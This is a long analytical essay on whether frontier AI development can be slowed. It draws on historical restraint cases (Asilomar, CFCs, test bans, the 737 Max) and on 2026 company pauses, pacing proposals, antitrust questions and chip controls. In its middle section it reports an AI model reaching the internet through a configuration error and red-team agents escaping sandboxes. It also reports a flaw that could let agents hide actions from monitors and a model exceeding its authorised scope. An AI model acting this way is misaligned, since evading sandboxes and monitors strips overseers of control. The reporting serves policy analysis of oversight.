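AI Impacts followed up with three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, which Korzekwa (2023) summarises in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. The first covers geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might prevent $1–10 trillion of damage a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. The second covers trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. The third covers nuclear power. Safety rules raised American construction costs about tenfold, and companies had less chance to learn how to build plants cheaply because they built fewer of them.

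Korzekwa's main doubt about these cases is that those who held back might not have kept much of the gain if they had gone ahead. A country that paid to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone, and a vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they build. The case studies therefore show that societies can give up a great deal of value, but they are weaker evidence that competitors will give up gains they could keep for themselves.

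### Six attempts at restraint

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the risk.

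*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) presents Asilomar as a solution to the same dilemma AI companies face. But the biologists were competing mainly for discoveries, because the biotechnology industry barely existed. They also depended on public money, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made precautions like Asilomar's a condition of its grants. Within a year, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

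A thriving biotechnology industry grew up under local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory there in 1976, the city asked a board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, to weigh the evidence. The board recommended safeguards much like Asilomar's. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge because the rules were clear. Because those rules let the research continue, the case provides little evidence about whether a halt would survive competition.

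The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while building a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its scientists defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Most other countries seem to have complied, partly because germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side.

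The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Two years later the three signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty needed no inspectors because other countries can detect the radioactive debris from a test in the air. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

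The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Its signatories tested underground instead, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and the mid-1980s. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if it limited the most visible activity, such as very large training runs, and developers shifted their effort to better algorithms.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments phased them out. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising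 for several years. Air measurements pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell.

Restraint on editing human embryos has worked without a global treaty. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit the practice. Grace points out that they hold back without an explicit agreement, even though edited citizens might make a country more competitive. But that advantage would take decades to appear, so a government loses little by waiting. Companies are only beginning to test this restraint, with American start-ups announcing research into embryo editing in 2025.

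Boeing's 737 Max is an example of failed self-regulation. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to use it without expensive new pilot training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator sessions. The Max had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people before regulators grounded the plane.

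| Case | What competitors stood to gain | Who had to agree | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Enforcement | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Discoveries, but little money yet | A small field of specialists | Partly, through colleagues and publications | Peer pressure, then grant conditions | About seven months for the pause; looser rules remain |
| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful military value | Every country able to make them | Rarely | No routine inspections | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
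| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Better warheads, also possible with underground tests | Three powers; two others refused | Yes, from debris | Fear that rivals would resume | Since 1963 for the signatories |
| CFCs | A small part of large companies' sales | A few big producers, then every country | Yes, from air samples | Trade restrictions and aid | Since the late 1980s, with some cheating |
| Edited babies | Fame and a possible future market | Every country with fertility clinics | Rarely; He revealed his own work | National laws and prison | Broadly, apart from He's experiment |
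| Boeing 737 Max | Aircraft orders worth billions | One company and its regulator | Not by airlines or pilots | Largely Boeing's own staff | It failed before the plane entered service |

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts Asilomar with the 737 Max and concludes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. The CFC case suggests that commercial rivals can show restraint when a rule binds them all, since DuPont gave up a product under a rule that also applied to its competitors. After reviewing other precedents, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also concludes that voluntary measures would not be enough for frontier AI, because companies and governments have too much to gain by breaking them.

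### How frontier AI compares

Restraint worked best when few actors mattered, others could see if someone broke the agreement, substitutes existed and the lost profit was small. The CFC agreement came closest to meeting all four conditions.

Frontier AI has fairly few actors, which makes restraint easier. A few companies train the leading models, and Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that limits on computing power are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

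But the number of capable actors could grow quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slowest rate an equally capable one would need about 400 chips five years from now. At the fastest rate, it would need fewer than 30 chips two years from now. A treaty among today's developers would then cover only some of the developers able to build such a model.

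Having few parties does not guarantee agreement either. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear materials under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1970. *The Closing Window* and similar proposals would face the same suspicion if their limits left one country permanently ahead.

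How easily a breach of limits on AI can be detected depends on when it happens. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Korzekwa objects that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can mistake a nuclear power plant for something else. Inspectors or monitoring devices might be able to tell the two kinds of data centre apart, if governments allowed them in.

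After training, detection is much harder. Barnett notes that a few chips can run a finished model and that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. In ease of detection, AI is therefore closer to atmospheric nuclear tests before training and to biological weapons afterwards. This is a strong reason to limit training rather than wait to see what a model can do.

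People disagree about whether AI has good substitutes. Aguirre proposes "Tool AI", systems that can be very capable but do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Such a tool might work just as well for a hospital that wants to find tumours in scans. But Tool AI would be designed to do less than the AI it is meant to replace, whereas CFC replacements did much the same job as CFCs. A company that wants to replace most of its office staff would probably not accept Tool AI, and demand from such companies is one reason developers expect large profits.

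Lost profit is the factor that most counts against restraint in frontier AI. A strict limit would threaten most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's expected income, whereas DuPont risked a few per cent of its revenue. Grace replies that giving up a product likely to kill its owner sacrifices no real profit, but this persuades only developers who think that outcome likely. Matthijs Maas, in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), also finds that past projects were easier to abandon when they needed long investment before producing anything profitable. AI is harder to abandon in this respect because developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

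Even a well-kept agreement on AI might not be enough. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of illegal production because the damage depended on the total amount of gas. If one AI system could cause a global catastrophe, as Korzekwa warns, catching 95% of violations might not prevent it.

### How much history can prove

Six cases are far too few to separate the effects of four conditions, especially when the cases differ in many other ways. They are also not a random sample. AI Impacts looked for resisted technologies by brainstorming, asking people and searching earlier work, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases it has not investigated. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates for a broader study of restraint, though many still need checking. Even if all of them proved to be real cases of restraint,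 we couldn't tell how common restraint is, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies people have considered.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and forget projects that governments cancelled, or assume those projects could never have worked. By his count, governments considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

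An unused technology is not always evidence that people chose to hold it back, though. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and some governments abandoned weapons because of cost or infighting. Only cases in which people held back deliberately and in time count as evidence, and a list of technologies alone does not show which cases those are. Even good precedents have limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses precedents to show that governments could carry out its plan, but treats the plan's effectiveness as a separate question.

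None of these technologies could do its own research. Scientists first warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol. During that time, CFCs could not help anyone find cheaper ways to make them or design smaller factories that inspectors would miss. AI could help people evade a treaty by improving algorithms until they need less hardware and by doing the work of researchers whom the treaty had restricted. Barnett therefore expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would have to cover some AI research as well as the chips, and that restraint would become far harder once AI could do that research itself.

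## Can the companies and governments involved slow it down?

Between July and December 2026, frontier developers paused training, held back models and asked governments to slow the whole industry. This period is the best test so far of whether anyone can steer AI development. A pause at one company slows the industry only if its rivals don't use the time to get ahead.

### When one company slows down

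OpenAI paused training twice. In August it announced that it had stopped some of the reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

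OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some of them escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through software flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. The company fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. So even a short pause can be useful if a developer has a specific task to do during it.

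Outsiders could check only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

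OpenAI's rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as the pause was ending. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Such decisions protect the public from a faulty product, but they don't necessarily slow development, since a company can still use an unreleased model in its research.

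Anthropic's main delay was to the start of pretraining for its next model, which it moved from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. It said it would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

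Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller given METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. Stopping all its work for six weeks would have reduced that to 92 weeks' worth, and most of its work continued.

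| Slowdown in 2026 | How long | Evidence for it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | OpenAI's own account | xAI released Grok 4.6 that month |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation in September | 11 days | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google announced Argon |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Press reports | Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon in late October |
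| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own account, including its share prospectus | Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November |

Google's releases show how little the industry slowed down. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, and The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. It replaced Argon, which was less than two months old. Neon can direct several copies of a smaller Gemini model working on one project.

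Neon scored 61 and ranked third on an index of general capability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). The leading model on that index had scored 58 at the end of September. If the scoring stayed the same, three models passed that score while the industry's leaders were calling for restraint.

Anthropic kept releasing products too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September call to slow down, and that two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. These releases are less inconsistent with the call than they seem, because a company can sell the models it has already trained while delaying the next one. But a slowdown that spares products still lets companies use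 the revenue from those models to train later ones.

The blog's stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can audit the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, won't see when pretraining starts, and have to rely on the company to decide when its security is good enough. The prospectus provides some evidence, because Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. An embedded evaluator could check the rest, but only if the company shares its plans in advance and lets the evaluator publish what happened.

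### When rivals try to slow down together

In July 2026, before any of these pauses, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability gains so that safety work and oversight can keep up.

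They wanted the option of slowing down but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. They also said that the world lacked the technical and political tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, which is close to the weak version of the claim that no one controls it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, however, OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training.

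Amodei turned the request into a plan on 12 September. The steps in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing access, similar to an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents. Banks already work with government supervisors in this way.
2. **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
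3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to study and correct their models. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did the same.

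The replies were more cooperative than one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg preferred each company to decide for itself. Seventeen days after the essay, leading developers signed an accord at the White House that, according to Amodei, recommended similar steps across the industry. But evaluators only make a slowdown easier to verify. The companies still had no common limit on their pace, which would require the biggest sacrifice from them.

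The companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. On 18 September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs accused the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs would have to show that there was an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may fall well short of one. A more definite and binding agreement would slow development more effectively, but it would also look more like the conduct that antitrust law forbids.

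The danger of AI may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 professional engineers defended their rule against competing on price before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this as a reason to restrain competition. An antitrust specialist surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case when warning agencies not to weigh lost competition against safety.

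Most of the specialists opposed a special exemption for AI companies. One recalled industry groups that had used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. Many wanted the authorities to give guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such guidance would let rivals share safety methods with less legal risk, but it is much less certain that it could cover an agreement to delay new models. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

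OpenAI nevertheless proposed a common limit in November. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each fragment of text, or token, a model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

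perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A model that typically gives it a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, this is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half.

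In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that the log-perplexity figures aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving the whole passage a log-probability of −90. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, the first has a log-perplexity of 0.69, while the second has a log-perplexity of 0.5 and seems far past the limit. Inspectors could avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also need test passages that neither company had used in training.

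A model can also become more capable without predicting text any better, which is a harder problem. Pachocki conceded that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer could therefore obey the limit during pretraining and make up the difference with reinforcement learning. This may be why Pachocki wanted other measurements used alongside perplexity (The Standard, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

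Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea a broader purpose on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose a limit on how far superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. One reason they give is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

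Diario TI points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Without those details, a developer that believed in the limit would still have to guess whether its rivals were observing it. OpenAI complains of this problem when it says that it makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow.

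### What governments did

A government can solve the problem of trust by imposing the same rule on everyone. Such a rule also removes most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another. The US government, which has authority over most frontier developers, chose not to do this in 2026. After Amodei's essay, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. At the end of September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported.

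His administration asked for promises instead. On 29 September the White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
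- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord.

A company could meet all of these deadlines without delaying the training of its next model. The auditors may still help steer AI development, because they could eventually check whether a developer was complying with a limit on its pace, though someone would have to set that limit first.

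On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. He proposed it because he thinks AI systems, which can't yet build their successors alone, may soon be able to. Anthropic will meanwhile wait 14 days as an experiment, though it may use the new model for safety and security work from the start.

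Unlike a pause, a fixed waiting period for each generation of models has a proportionally larger effect as research speeds up. Suppose each generation takes six months to build and helps to build the next. A 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it about 50% longer. If AI became so good at research that the rest of the cycle took only a month, the 14-day wait would make the cycle nearly 50% longer and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. However good AI became at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year to build on one another, and a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26.

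These figures overstate the effect, because developers would keep using the previous model while they waited. They could also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". Someone also has to decide which work is safety research. A tool for finding flaws in a model's reasoning, for instance, could help make the next model both safer and more capable.

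In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's idea of responsible practice badly inadequate but supports two other parts of Dario Amodei's proposal. Under the proposal, states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with a federal law would not protect companies from lawsuits over harm. A public agency or licensed testers could also block a dangerous model's training or release.

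Anthropic had asked for less in private. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let a federal judge halt a model only if the Commerce Department requested it and the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, although an Anthropic employee soon said that the company would revise that part. The difference is a reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, but it doesn't prove that the later essay was insincere, because companies often ask legislators for what they think can pass. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

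An American law slowing AI development would not bind China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Axios and The Express Tribune. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, but the two governments would need some contact of this kind before they could agree on limits.

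### Why chips are the easiest place to enforce a limit

A government that wanted to slow AI development would probably start with chips and data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, using ASML's machines, and Nvidia designs the largest share. The United States has used this bottleneck since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, including many that foreign companies make with American technology. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is also hard to hide, because it needs roughly 140 megawatts, about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes.

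A general limit could work like this:

1. Chipmakers record who buys advanced chips and where they install them.
2. Owners of large data centres declare big training runs in advance.
3. Inspectors compare the declarations with the number of chips and the electricity they use.
4. If a developer breaks the limit, the government stops further deliveries or orders the data centre to shut down the run.

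Controlling chip sales alone would leave developers with the chips they already have. If the stock of chips stopped growing, better algorithms would still roughly triple effective compute each year, based on Genewein and colleagues' estimates. Effective compute would then double about 1.6 times a year instead of 3.3, so a complete freeze on new chips would cut the pace by roughly half. The slowdown might be greater, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

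Amodei's waiting period would be hard to enforce through chips, because the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to running AI systems that do research. Telling these uses apart requires access to the company's records or software, which is a job for embedded evaluators. Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several sites, each small enough that they don't have to declare it.

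Using the bottleneck also requires cooperation between countries. Washington needs the Dutch government's help to control ASML's machines and Taiwan's help to control TSMC's chips. China is building its own chip industry, and tighter controls give it more reason to do so. A limit on chips would therefore work best at first, and would allow time to reach an agreement that didn't depend on the bottleneck.

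### Who gains from a slowdown?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a newcomer would have to cover the same costs with far less money. The blog also notes that Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or a financial event, though it admits it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

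Evaluation probably costs too little to keep out a serious competitor. METR's review of Anthropic took the work of about two and a half people, and anyone trying to reach the frontier already needs billions of dollars' worth of chips. Amodei's law would also apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a company further behind could keep catching up while the leaders waited. The suspicion is more reasonable about a private agreement, because companies that set a limit among themselves could choose one that suited their own technology, and outsiders would have little say in it.

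Trump objects that if America slows down, only China benefits. Amodei shares some of this concern, and opposes a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by denying China advanced chips.

This answer works better for short delays than for long ones. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. A six-week delay would use up about a sixth of their lead. Waiting 90 days with each generation of models would use up all of it in three generations, if each wait slowed them by the full 90 days and China kept going at the same speed. So the objection is weak against the delays companies have imposed on themselves, but stronger against the much longer ones they propose for everyone. Chinese developers would probably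 slow down somewhat too, since they learn a good deal from American models. But a long slowdown would need either effective chip controls or China's agreement.

### What six months of slowing down shows

Several companies deliberately slowed some of their own work, for between 11 days and at least six weeks, and gave up time or sales to do it. But nobody slowed the industry as a whole. Rivals released new models during every pause, and no company or government set a limit that applied to all of them. The record therefore fits well with the weak version of the claim, that nobody today could reliably slow AI development in time.

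The record supports the strong version much less, because nobody tried the measures most likely to work. No government made developers wait or limited their use of chips, so the continued race doesn't show that such rules would fail. The spread of embedded evaluators is weak evidence against the strong version. Rivals accepted this new form of outside scrutiny within weeks, although accepting scrutiny is a much smaller step than accepting a limit.

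People who hold the strong version could reply that competition stopped governments from trying and always will. Trump did give competition with China as his reason. But Amodei and Altman face the same competition and have still asked for limits, so competitive pressure doesn't lead everyone to the same choice. American politics can also change, and Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A different Congress or president might still refuse to slow AI development, or might try and fail, but one president's refusal in 2026 doesn't show that no government could do it.

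## Is "no one is in control" the right description?

OpenAI's leaders chose to pause training in September 2026, and President Trump chose not to slow the industry down. Because people visibly make choices like these, some critics think it is wrong to say that no one controls AI development. Others accept the description but don't find it alarming. They argue that AI will change society slowly, that nobody ever controlled history, or that processes nobody controls often work well.

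### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which are also important technologies. They mean that people can stay in charge of AI with familiar tools, such as audits, liability and safety rules, and that the technology doesn't determine its own future.

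Narayanan and Kapoor separate methods, applications and adoption. Methods are advances in what AI can do, such as large language models. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption begins when people decide to use the products, and organisations take much longer to change how they work. A better method can arrive suddenly, but it affects the economy only after the other two stages, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

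Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric power and left the rest of the building as it was, which gained them little. The big gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, when owners rebuilt factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Learning from the real world is slow too. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but developing self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on public roads had to be safe. Narayanan pointed out in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that trials of a new medical treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

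Agents' reliability has also improved much more slowly than their accuracy. Narayanan's team tested models that three frontier companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check everything it does.

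Narayanan and Kapoor think that control lies mostly with the people and organisations that use AI. A capable system can do little until someone gives it access to bank accounts, machines or decisions. Its users can limit that access, monitor what it does, install automatic cut-offs and make its actions reversible. Narayanan compares future office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting.

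They expect markets to reward this kind of care. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit social media went differently, because harm was hard to trace to a particular product and regulators were slow to act. They also don't analyze military AI.

None of this means that anyone can stop or slow AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the techniques are widely known and costs keep falling. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they say restrictions could delay its spread by a few months at most. They come close to agreeing that no one can steer development, but they think this matters much less than how people use the results. They also say AI has no physical bottleneck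 like enriched uranium, but a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so they may be too pessimistic about restrictions on training.

The evidence on adoption has mostly supported them. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (Persuasion), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI now writes most code but the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing it, and checking, delivering and taking responsibility for it. AI has mainly sped up the writing. Even if writing took no time, the whole job would still take two-thirds as long, so engineers would be only 1.5 times as productive. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

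The incidents of 2026 fit the theory less well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the Hugging Face breach happened during tests, partly with a model that OpenAI used only internally. They had also expected organisations to shut down and redesign a system that misbehaved in minor tasks before trusting it with more, but OpenAI continued its tests after the first warnings.

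On the other hand, the breach looks much like an ordinary security failure. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. The defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as giving a system no more access than it needs, might well have prevented the break-in. The case therefore supports their remedies, but it also gives reason to doubt their confidence that companies will use them.

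Slow adoption also gives no protection against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their May 2026 essay, noting that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. A large bank may manage this, but a small hospital with old software could take years to catch up.

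AI research is another exception to slow adoption, because a frontier developer invents the methods, builds the tools and uses them itself. Anthropic's rapid handover of research to Claude is an example. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if recursive self-improvement happens. According to *At a glance*, their list of essays, they reported early evidence in August 2026 from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

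Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but is not alarmed by it. He expects it to improve qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, much more than creativity, which researchers barely know how to test. Even a system that built its own successor would have to wait for clinical trials, which is a good reason to expect cures for diseases to take years. This argument is much less reassuring about hacking, because a computer can check almost immediately whether an attack has worked.

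### The people who decide

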